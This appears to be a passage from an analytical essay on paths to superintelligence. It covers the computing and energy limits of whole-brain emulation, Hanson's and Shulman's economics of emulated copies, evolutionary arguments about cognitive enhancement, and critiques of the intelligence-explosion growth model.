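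Showing that a model has copied an individual's knowledge requires a harder test. Researchers could train some flies to avoid one odour and others to avoid a different one, map their brains, and give the maps to modellers who do not know which fly learned what. If the models avoided the same odours as the original flies much more often than chance, the maps would have preserved a memory in a form that a computer can use. Nobody has yet reported passing this test, although a fly's memory of one smell is a very simple case.

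## What a person running on a computer could gain

A working whole-brain emulation would start out only as able as the person it copied. Its owners could then run it faster, run many copies, or change the emulated brain. Whether the copy is conscious, or is the same person, is a separate question from what it can do.

### Running faster

The speed of an emulation depends on a simple ratio:

speed-up = available computing power / computing power needed for real time.

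A model that tracks individual spikes needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second to run a human brain at normal speed. A machine that supplied 10²¹ would run the model 100 times faster. The emulation would then be a speed superintelligence, able to do a century of thinking every year.

A computer usually delivers far less computing power than its specification lists. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes of a Chinese supercomputer. The program sustained about 24 quadrillion operations a second, or 1% of those nodes' peak, because memory and communication were its main limits. To save memory, it regenerated synapses by formula as needed instead of storing them. An emulation of a particular person could not do that, because its synapses hold what that person has learned.

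The power supply has to grow with the speed:

power = synaptic signals per second × energy per signal × speed-up.

If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses carries one signal a second, its 20 watts come to 200 femtojoules per signal (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) cites a range of 19 to 760 femtojoules and compares computers that have simulated the same small circuit, the roughly 100,000 neurons under one square millimetre of cortex. The fastest digital system ran the circuit at 20 times normal speed and used 48 nanojoules per signal, 240,000 times the 200 femtojoules estimated for the brain.

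Specialised chips might use much less energy. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026) estimates the energy use of chips like Intel's Loihi 2, which process spikes directly. Its figures imply about 23 picojoules per signal for the synapses alone. The table applies each figure to a whole brain at normal speed, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| System | Energy per signal | Power | Electricity for an hour of thought |
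|---|---|---|---|
| Living brain | 200 femtojoules | 20 watts | 0.2 cents |
| Loihi 2-class chips, synapses only | 23 picojoules | 2.3 kilowatts | 23 cents |
| Fastest digital system, 2023 | 48 nanojoules | 4.8 megawatts | $480 |

Running 100 times faster takes 100 times the power, which raises the last row to 480 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The energy used for each hour of thought stays the same.

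Both machine figures are probably too low for a real emulation. The small circuit has very simple neurons and fixed synapses, and Senk and colleagues warn that learning would increase the energy needed. Chips also draw power while idle. At the density of Oh and Lee's largest example, a human brain would fill about 360,000 chips, and an idle draw of only a tenth of a watt per chip would add 36 kilowatts. Oh and Lee's estimate was also 11 to 22 times too low for one published workload.

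### What caps the speed

Sandberg and Bostrom expected even early emulations to run close to real time, since researchers tend to choose models that fit their machines. Going much faster takes more than adding processors, because the processors have to exchange spikes. In *OACM*, Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe communication and waiting for other processors as the most time-consuming part of large brain simulations. Their method lets each processor run ahead for several steps, then redo the work if a late spike arrives. It made a model of a marmoset's brain run up to 1.4 times faster.

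Such models usually advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond. At 100 times normal speed, the computer has one microsecond to complete each step, but sending a message between machines takes about half a microsecond on a modern link and five on an older one. Graphics chips have a similar problem. One program has to start four separate operations per step, each with a delay of at least 2.5 microseconds, and this alone limits it to about ten times normal speed.

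These limits come from present equipment. A spike takes about 15 milliseconds to cross a real brain, while light crosses 100 metres of optical fibre in half a microsecond, one 30,000th of the time. An emulation spread across a large hall could therefore run thousands of times faster than a biological brain before signal delays limited its speed, provided that neurons with very short connections were on the same chip. BrainScaleS, a system that gives each neuron its own analogue circuit, already runs 10,000 times faster than biology, but it can hold only a scaled-down version of the square-millimetre circuit.

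The outside world would not speed up with the emulation. If a share p of a job is thinking and the rest is waiting, a speed-up of S shortens the whole job by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / S).

A mathematician who spends 99% of a project thinking would finish it about 50 times faster if that thinking sped up 100 times. A biologist who spends half the time waiting for cells to grow would finish only about twice as fast, even if thinking sped up further. Better planning could reduce the number of experiments, but somebody would still have to do the rest. Computers would also seem slower, since a calculation that takes an hour would feel like four days.

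In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagined giving a fast emulation a body small enough to keep up with it. A person seven millimetres tall could move about 260 times as fast as we do, with a brain that used 16 watts. But he assumed mechanical computers built at the scale of molecules, which nobody has made, and a brain model that needs only 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the model needed 10¹⁹, the same hardware would use 160 kilowatts, too much for a body that small.

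Hanson also suspected that a mind might reach its capacity after a few hundred or a few thousand years of experience, and then go mad or stop learning. An emulation running at 100 times normal speed would have 300 years of experience after three calendar years. Its owners could restore an earlier saved version, but they would lose whatever it had learned since.

### An economy of copies

The same computing power that runs one mind at 1,000 times normal speed can run 1,000 minds at normal speed. Copies are a form of collective superintelligence, and unlike human recruits, they arrive fully trained. If an emulation spent ten years learning a profession, every copy made afterward would already know it.

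In a 1994 essay, Hanson works out what this would do to wages. Suppose that lawyers earn $100 an hour, the hardware to run one costs $10 an hour, and one emulated lawyer finds life worth living on $12 an hour. She can borrow the money to make a copy of herself, and the copy can repay the loan from her earnings. Both gain from making more copies until competition drives the wage down to about $12. Only a few such people are needed to transform a profession, and most of its members might then be copies of one person.

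In *The Age of Em*, Hanson suggests that the world economy might double in size every few weeks once such workers were cheap. At three weeks per doubling, it would grow about 170,000-fold in a year. Power stations and chip factories, which are slow to build, would have to grow at a similar rate. A million copies would use more electricity than the world now generates if each drew 4.8 megawatts, or the output of about two large reactors if each drew 2.3 kilowatts.

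Hanson's scenario assumes that engineers can transfer a brain to a computer without understanding how it thinks, that the law allows copying, and that enough people agree to it. It also assumes that emulation arrives before human-level artificial intelligence. He expected the age of emulations to end once AI could do the same work at a competitive cost. AI is now far ahead of emulation, so that age might be very short or never begin.

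Hanson often predicts emulations' behaviour from how people typically behave, but he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, carefully chosen group. A critique published by Econlib (2016) challenges this reliance on typical behaviour, asking why employers would not choose the most "robot-like" people. The objection seems right, and Hanson's own essay supports it, since he expected competition to favour people with unusual values who would work hard for very little.

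Copies of one person also think alike. Hanson admits that this could be a handicap in creative work. Its effect is easy to calculate when a group pools its judgements. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of r, then N members are only as good as

N / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r at 0.5, a million copies are worth two independent judges. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* finds that groups often outperform individuals of similar average intelligence, but those groups consisted of different people. A million copies could still split up a large task, and they would drift apart as they gained different experience.

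### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that groups of copies would do best if their members were willing to be deleted for the good of the group. People work much less well when they are tired, bored or distracted. The owners of an emulation could save its state regularly and find the saved state in which it worked best. For each short task, they would start a copy from that state, then delete it and use the hardware for the next task. For longer tasks, one copy would first learn the background, and the owners would save its state as a new starting point.

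Shulman thought frequently restarting copies could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. That is plausible, since someone who does their best work for three hours a day spends the other 21 on worse work, rest and sleep. Frequent restarts would also keep the copies' values the same, so they could trust one another without contracts.

The plan depends on finding capable people who would accept deletion. In a 2009 survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. But he acknowledges that the question was about a person's own continuation, whereas a deleted worker would leave behind only other copies. He thinks some people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

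Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies could coordinate through property, contracts and trade, as people already do. A copy could agree before its creation to stop when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He also pointed out that when copies adapt to different jobs, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. If only one copy survives, the skills the others learned are lost. This is a serious problem for Shulman's plan, because short-lived copies can pass on facts and written notes but not an expert's practised judgement.

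### Thoughts no human can have

A person running 1,000 times faster, or as 1,000 copies, still has a human mind. If some ideas are too complex for any human to grasp, neither more speed nor more copies will help anyone understand them. Vinge made the same point about merely speeding up a dog's mind.

The usual reply is that time and the number of people working limit much intellectual achievement. Andrew Wiles worked for about seven years on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. An emulation running at 100 times normal speed could do the same amount of work in less than four weeks. About 100 mathematicians spent decades classifying the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, and their proofs fill thousands of pages. No one could do all of that work alone in an ordinary lifetime, but a very able emulation might. People can also write down what they cannot hold in their heads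 and check it line by line.

The history of science and art only partly supports the reply. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* wrote that there may be 1,000 to 10,000 times as many trained composers today as in the great age of Vienna, but not 1,000 Mozarts. He blamed a shortage of attention, because people mostly read the papers that others already cite. If he is right, one fast mind would do better than many copies, since it would not have to compete for readers. He also said that several teams were close to finding the structure of DNA, and that any group with the right tools could have found it within months. More researchers would make such a discovery sooner, but this does not show that they could make discoveries beyond human reach.

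An emulation running fast enough, or in enough copies, could far surpass any living person in fields such as mathematics, where most of the work is thinking. The result would depend heavily on whose brain was copied, since a century of thought by Einstein would contribute much more to physics than a century by most other people. Nobody knows how many important ideas are beyond what humans could understand, however long they thought.

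### Changing the copied brain

Only editing the emulated brain could produce quality superintelligence. An emulation is not limited by skull size or blood supply. Its conduction delays are set in software, and adding neurons does not push the others apart. Hofman's ceiling on brain volume therefore does not apply to it.

The computer would still have to store and update every connection between neurons. Connecting each of 86 billion neurons to every other would take about 7 × 10²¹ connections, some 74 million times as many as a brain with 100 trillion synapses has. Doubling the number of neurons while keeping the usual number of synapses for each is much more practical, since it roughly doubles the computing power needed.

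Knowing what to change is harder. Copying a brain requires knowing only how each part responds, but improving it also requires understanding what the parts achieve together. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between these two kinds of knowledge.

Even an edit that seems helpful could do harm. Shortening every delay might disrupt the relative timing of signals, and many synapses change strength according to which neuron fires first. New neurons need connections of suitable strength to suitable cells, and slightly too much excitation in a feedback loop can cause runaway activity.

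Shulman suggested trial and error in place of understanding. Experimenters would make thousands or millions of copies of an emulation, alter each in a way that imitates a drug, an operation or a genetic change, and keep the ones that performed best. He expected most alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, which is a strong moral objection to the method if emulations can suffer.

Testing edits on an emulation has two advantages over testing people. The edited and unedited versions can start from the same saved state, and neither remembers taking the test before. But small gains would be hard to detect. If an emulation's IQ scores varied from one test to the next as much as a person's do, reliably detecting a one-point gain would take about 800 runs of each version. A short test would also miss harm that appears only after years, such as madness or a change in values. Shulman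 feared that competition would push owners to accept such risks.

### Teaching a larger cortex

New cortex would contain no knowledge, so the emulation would have to learn to use it. Gros's rule implies roughly 30 years of training for a doubled brain. At 100 times normal speed, that training would take less than four months, so speed could remove much of the objection that it takes too long.

Running on a computer would not in itself give a person the experience that a larger cortex needs to learn from. They could read books and explore simulated worlds at any speed, but they could not speed up conversations with ordinary people or experiments on real objects. With too little varied experience, a larger cortex might still memorise instead of generalising.

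An adult's brain may also make poor use of added cortex, as suggested by the limited success of cochlear implants in people born deaf who first receive them as adults. Making an emulation's synapses as changeable as a child's might help it use the new cortex, but could also overwrite what the person already knew. Starting with a child's brain would avoid that problem, but Hanson doubted that early emulations could correctly model how a brain develops. Modellers would need to know how synapses change over years and how growing neurons connect to the right cells, and they cannot yet measure either across a whole mammalian brain.

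## Arguments that enhancement would not follow a simple path

### Why evolution has not done it already

Natural selection has shaped brains for more than 500 million years, so any easy improvement it missed needs an explanation. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) use this idea to test proposed enhancements. Their "evolutionary optimality challenge" is to explain why, if a change would be an improvement, people have not already evolved that way. If nobody can find a good answer, the change probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed.

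The evolutionary optimality challenge mostly does not apply to medicine, because a repair returns the body to a state that evolution has already tested. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) suggest in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* that tampering with the body often backfires, and that a vague awareness of this lies behind the common view that therapy is fine but enhancement is suspect.

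One good answer to the challenge is that conditions have changed since our ancestors foraged on the savannah, so a trait that was harmful then might help now. Another is that people want things that don't increase their number of descendants. Contraception is the clearest example, and a greater gift for mathematics might enrich someone's life without leading to more children. But anyone who gives the second answer should be able to explain how the trait would have reduced the number of descendants, and be willing to accept that effect.

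Evolution may also have been unable to make the change. Living cells cannot build silicon chips, and natural selection cannot reach a useful trait if the intermediate stages are harmful. People would probably be better off without an appendix, but a small appendix becomes infected more easily than a large one, so selection cannot gradually eliminate it.

Even a helpful mutation takes a long time to spread. If each copy gives its carrier an advantage s, the mutation goes from one in 10,000 copies of the gene to half of them in about

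9.2 / s generations.

A mutation with a 0.1% advantage therefore takes 9,200 generations to spread, or 230,000 years at 25 years per generation, and one with a 10% advantage takes 2,300 years. Bostrom and Sandberg give these figures for a recessive mutation, which works only in people with two copies, but the figures apply to a mutation that helps with every copy. A recessive mutation with a 0.1% advantage would take about ten million generations, because at first almost nobody would have two copies, so correcting the error strengthens their argument.

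A good defence of genetic enhancement is that favourable variants spread slowly, so the fact that they have not reached everyone is little evidence that they do harm. In the simplified version of Hsu's calculation, each favourable copy adds 0.15 IQ points, a hundredth of a standard deviation. Even if people one standard deviation above average had 10% more children, which would be very strong selection, a single copy would give an advantage of only 0.1%. The variant would then take another 9,200 generations to go from half of all copies to nearly all of them.

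### A brain that needs more food

An intervention that made the brain 10% larger would increase its energy use by about 41 kilocalories a day, less than the energy in half a banana. Between siblings, a 10% larger brain volume is associated with about 2.7 more IQ points.

The extra food a larger brain needs could have mattered a great deal to foragers in a bad season, especially for a baby. A newborn's brain accounts for about 60% of its metabolism, so a brain 10% larger would need about 6% more food. Selection might have rejected the larger brain because food was scarce, but most people in rich countries no longer face that scarcity. Bostrom and Sandberg therefore give "a green light" to hypothetical treatments that moderately increase brain growth in the womb or slightly prolong it in infancy. They are more careful about drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep does more than save energy and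 extra food would not replace its other functions.

Showing that an evolutionary limit on brain size no longer applies removes one reason to doubt enhancement, but its proponents acknowledge that others may remain. A brain that grows for longer may need a longer childhood, and overgrown brains can have seizures. The history of farming cannot settle whether larger brains would be beneficial, because farming began only about 400 generations ago, and a rare variant would have needed a reproductive advantage of more than 2% to become common in that time. Some studies of skulls suggest that human brains have shrunk since the last ice age, though other researchers dispute this.

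### When more of an ability is worse

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig argued in 2011 that enhancers rest on a false assumption, that more of a mental ability is always better. Concentration is their main example. Somebody working through a series of problems gains less and less from each one as time passes, but also loses time by switching. In their illustration, t seconds on a problem yield 1 − e^(−0.6t), and switching takes five seconds, so the yield per second is

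(1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5).

The yield is highest for a stay of about 2.9 seconds, and staying either half or twice as long lowers it by 14%. A drug that made people persist longer would help those who give up too soon and hinder those who already persist long enough. This is consistent with trials in which weaker performers improved and stronger ones did not.

A gain in one ability can also weaken another. Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian with an extraordinary memory, complained that he could not remember faces because he noticed every change of expression. People with a large working memory are more likely to miss their own name in a background conversation. Hills and Hertwig think evolution has already found the best balance between such abilities. If each ability has diminishing returns, the gain from increasing one beyond that balance is smaller than the loss from weakening the other.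 They think a mind enhanced in every ability is possible but extremely unlikely.

That seems too pessimistic. A curve is nearly flat around its peak, so small departures from the optimum do little harm. In their own illustration, staying 10% longer than the best time lowers the yield by only 0.3%. The balance that evolution found also suited survival on the savannah, where people needed to notice a predator at the edge of vision, and an accountant can safely do without some of that alertness.

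Trade-offs between mental abilities are compatible with general intelligence, the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others. Rich people tend to have both better houses and better cars, although money spent on one cannot be spent on the other. Similarly, some people may have more to divide among their abilities, perhaps because they carry fewer harmful genetic variants. If so, an enhancement that adds to the total should run into fewer trade-offs than a drug that shifts the balance between abilities.

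### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a different case against rapid progress in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), a reply to Kurzweil, who expected machines to overtake people by 2045. They argued that the deeper scientists look into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become, an effect they called the complexity brake. They also argued that breakthroughs in understanding the brain come irregularly, so nobody should expect them to follow the smooth curve of computing power.

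AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen's argument step by step. Human-level software could come from understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch, and Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. AI Impacts objects that he offers no measures of progress. Without them, knowing that much work remains and that progress is slow is not enough to estimate when the work will be finished.

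Two measures of progress toward brain emulation, the price of mapping neurons and the rate of recording them, have improved steadily with little sign of slowing. At current rates of improvement, however, neither will be sufficient for a human emulation by the 2040s.

Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that people can scan and simulate a system without understanding it. This is true of the system as a whole, but they still need to know how its parts behave. Very crude knowledge of the parts was enough to simulate the fruit fly's feeding circuit, but a complete wiring map was not enough to simulate the worm.

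The complexity brake has failed as a claim about machines. Allen and Greaves thought that the necessary software would require a deep scientific understanding of cognition, but by late 2026 AI developed without that understanding was solving famous open problems in mathematics. Embryo selection also works without anyone knowing what most of the genetic variants do. But both methods rely on large numbers of examples, and nobody has examples of brains well beyond the human range. Anyone designing such a brain would need either to understand it or to learn by trial and error, so the complexity brake could still apply to that work.

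### Curves that don't continue

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thought the story of accelerating progress was too simple. In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), he pointed out that his grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and computers, and he doubted that his own lifetime had brought as much change. Readers replied with long lists of things he had left out, but such lists cannot settle the question because the result depends on what each person counts.

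Nordmann's example of a brain-computer interface is more useful. In 2002 people could use one to send a computer 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, or five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that these devices would match speech by 2020. Extending a straight line through his two figures gives 28 letters a minute in 2025, while an exponential curve gives 7.6 million. The speech decoder used at home in 2025 produced about 280 letters a minute.

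Nordmann was right that two points on a graph are very weak evidence about the future. He expected the effort of concentration to keep such devices far slower than speech, but the decoder reached about a third of the speed of a clear spoken presentation. Much of the improvement came from the new approach of decoding attempted speech with the help of a language model. One of his readers had similarly argued that when one technology levels off, its limit often starts the growth of another.

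### Is there one scale to climb?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly objects to the idea of "smarter than humans" itself. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on his blog The Technium in 2017, he argues that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities with no single measure. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, and a calculator is better at sums than any person. Kelly sees human intelligence as one specialised mixture among countless possible ones, and he argues that no mind can be best at everything because every design involves trade-offs.

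His premise is largely right, since IQ does not extend to other species and nobody can place an octopus and a horse on a single scale of intelligence. But his conclusion does not follow, and Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* also finds it unconvincing. Comparing minds does not always require a single scale. A mind that did better than another at every task people cared about would be more capable, however anyone weighted the tasks. Even a few decisive advantages can be enough to give one mind power over another. People can cut down squirrels' trees, even though squirrels are better at remembering where acorns are buried.

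Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restates the case for runaway progress without the word "intelligence". The argument needs an ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with even more of that ability, and a link between it and other abilities that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. That link may be weak. Chalmers does not assume that wisdom or happiness would increase along with programming skill, and abilities that go together in people may not go together in other kinds of minds.

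*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that we should expect AI to be superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same field. The results of 2026 fit this pattern: AI excelled at mathematics but still fell short of the standard Epoch AI sets for its own staff. Kelly was right to expect minds with uneven abilities, but such minds can still transform a field.

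Kelly also asks why humans could not already be at the maximum level of intelligence, given that no known physical quantity is infinite. Chalmers points out that it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had only recently reached that limit. Scarce food and difficult births could explain why our brains did not evolve to be larger, and neither is related to the limits of thought.

He objects to emulation because of its cost. He thinks only something very like living tissue could produce human-like thought at human speed, and that having a baby would then be cheaper. Present chips use far more power than a brain, and this may well keep emulation expensive for a long time. But engineers have reduced the cost of computing many times, and an emulation, unlike a person, could be copied once it had learned a profession.

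### Invention as the work of many people

Raising one person's intelligence may matter less than people expect, because inventions rarely come from one mind. Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argued in 2016 that a society works as a "collective brain". Most new ideas come from small improvements, lucky accidents and combinations of existing ideas, so progress depends on how many people are connected, how accurately they learn from one another and how much they differ. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, a later statement of this view, says that innovations don't depend on a particular innovator, just as thoughts don't depend on a particular neuron.

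Experiments support part of this. In 2014 Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues gave volunteers a difficult image-editing task and had them pass on what they learned to the next group. Skills improved much more when newcomers could learn from five people instead of one. After ten rounds, the worst performer with five teachers did better than the best performer with one. In 2019 Maxime Derex and colleagues asked chains of people to adjust the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. The wheels got faster from one person to the next, but people later in the chain understood the physics no better than those before them.

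An enhancement that helps many people a little could do more for science than one that creates a few geniuses. In a field of 10,000 equally productive researchers, making one person ten times as productive would raise total output by 0.09%, while making everyone 10% more productive would raise it by 10%.

However, researchers are not equally productive, and differences in ability still matter among the most able. David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and colleagues followed children who had scored in the top 1% on a mathematics test at about 13. Those in the top quarter of this group later earned more scientific doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter. Quicker learners should also copy skills more accurately, which would make the collective brain work better. And some problems, such as a long proof, are hard to divide among many people.

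The collective argument has turned out to be weaker for machines than it seems. An AI system trained on much of what people have written starts with a large part of the collective brain's knowledge, and the mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can add to that knowledge.

### Methods that can be extended

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires more than one successful enhancement, because each improved mind has to be able to produce a better one. Chalmers says that this needs an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent results. He argues that ordinary reproduction does not qualify, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation does not qualify either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

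An emulation could still help by running fast or by teaching researchers how brains work. But the next step would require another method. Chalmers also regards enhancing a brain with a biological core as "at best a first stage", since the brain's speed and architecture would eventually limit it.

Embryo selection is more extendible than Chalmers considers ordinary reproduction to be. Better polygenic scores and repeated rounds of selection would both increase the gain, although the scores become unreliable outside the group of people whose data were used to build them. Chalmers counted machine learning among the extendible methods, and its progress since 2010 supports his view, because developers have repeatedly improved their systems by enlarging them and training them for longer.

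The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang doubts that intelligence helps much in creating more intelligence. The Intrinsic Perspective quotes his observation that nobody with an IQ of 130 or 160 has been able to raise another person's from 70 to 100. Societies have had more success than individuals. Average scores rose by about three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, probably because of schooling and better health, and adding iodine to salt prevents some intellectual disability. But an intelligence explosion would require each gain to make the next one easier, and there is no sign that these gains did.

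### The growth equation

One equation covers most of this disagreement:

dI/dt = c × I^a.

The rate of improvement can be written as dI/dt = cI^a, where I is the ability of whatever is doing the improving, c sets the starting speed, and a measures how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. In his 2014 book, Bostrom calculates this rate by dividing the effort put into design by the difficulty of each further unit of improvement. If effort is proportional to I, then a is 1 when the difficulty stays constant, 2 when it falls as 1/I, and 0 when it rises in proportion to I.

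Starting from I = 1, the solution is e^(ct) when a is 1, and otherwise

I = (1 + (1 − a) × c × t)^(1 / (1 − a)).

The table sets c at 0.1, so that ability initially grows by about 10% per round of improvement.

| Value of a | Rounds to double | Rounds to grow tenfold | Rounds to grow a thousandfold | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 43 | 612 | Growth keeps slowing in percentage terms |
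| 0.9 | 7.2 | 26 | 100 | Growth slows gently in percentage terms |
| 1 | 6.9 | 23 | 69 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 21 | 50 | Infinite after 100 rounds |
| 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 | Infinite after 10 rounds |

For any a above 1, the equation must stop applying at some point, because nothing real becomes infinite. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to the world's population. Their curve reached infinity in 2026, while the actual population is a little over eight billion.

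The early rows also show why a is so hard to measure. The first doubling takes 7.2 rounds if a is 0.9 and 6.7 rounds if a is 1.1, a difference too small to detect in almost any real data. Yet percentage growth keeps slowing when a is 0.9, while a value of 1.1 leads to an explosion.

Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he says that a fairly small difference between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single example from the start of computing, when the easy ideas were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than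 he was, and they did not design computers.

Thorstad expects growth to slow for several reasons. Good ideas become harder to find. For example, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process, as slow experiments would hold back a fast emulation. Energy, materials and the size of atoms set further limits.

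Thorstad's best-known example, the computer chip, is less clear than he suggests. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, growing about three-million-fold. By the end, keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research as it had at the start, and Thorstad concludes that improvement became more difficult. But later doublings added far more transistors than earlier ones, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. By Bostrom's definition, which counts effort per unit of improvement, chips became easier to improve.

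These figures imply that the research needed for each doubling grew as about the 0.19 power of the number of transistors. If the chips had done the research themselves, and their research output had risen in proportion to their number of transistors, a would have been about 1.8. If their output had risen only as the 0.1 power of that number, a would have been about 0.9. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not rule out an explosion. Whether one occurs also depends on how much better a more powerful machine is at research. These figures do not measure that, because people did most of the research.

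Thorstad's stronger argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. He cites a 2022 survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and other tasks.

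Even this depends on the choice of scale. Every 400 points of chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers acknowledges that an explosion on one measure of intelligence can be slow growth on another. IQ scores cannot be used to choose between measures, because they only rank people.

The progress of AI up to 2026 does not establish the value of *a* either. It has been much faster than most sceptics expected, but developers were also spending far more on chips, data and staff. To isolate *a*, researchers would have to hold those inputs constant and measure how much faster a more capable system improved its successor, over enough rounds to distinguish 0.9 from 1.1. Nobody has yet completed a single such round with human enhancement.

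### How long each round takes

The equation measures time in rounds of improvement, which can vary greatly in length. A child born with an enhanced brain needs about 25 years to grow up and learn enough to improve the method. With growth starting at 10% a round, even if *a* is 2, ability would take 125 years to double and the curve would reach infinity only after 250. If a software system could produce a better version of itself every month, ability would double in five months and the curve would reach infinity in ten.

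A laboratory could complete several rounds of embryo selection in a few years, but it would choose by the same score each time, without help from the people it hoped to create. A mistake might affect thousands of children before anyone noticed.

A fast emulation would fall in between. At 100 times normal speed, it could complete 25 years of study in three months and then start working to improve itself. But the parts of that work that needed new chips or living tissue would still take as long as they do now.
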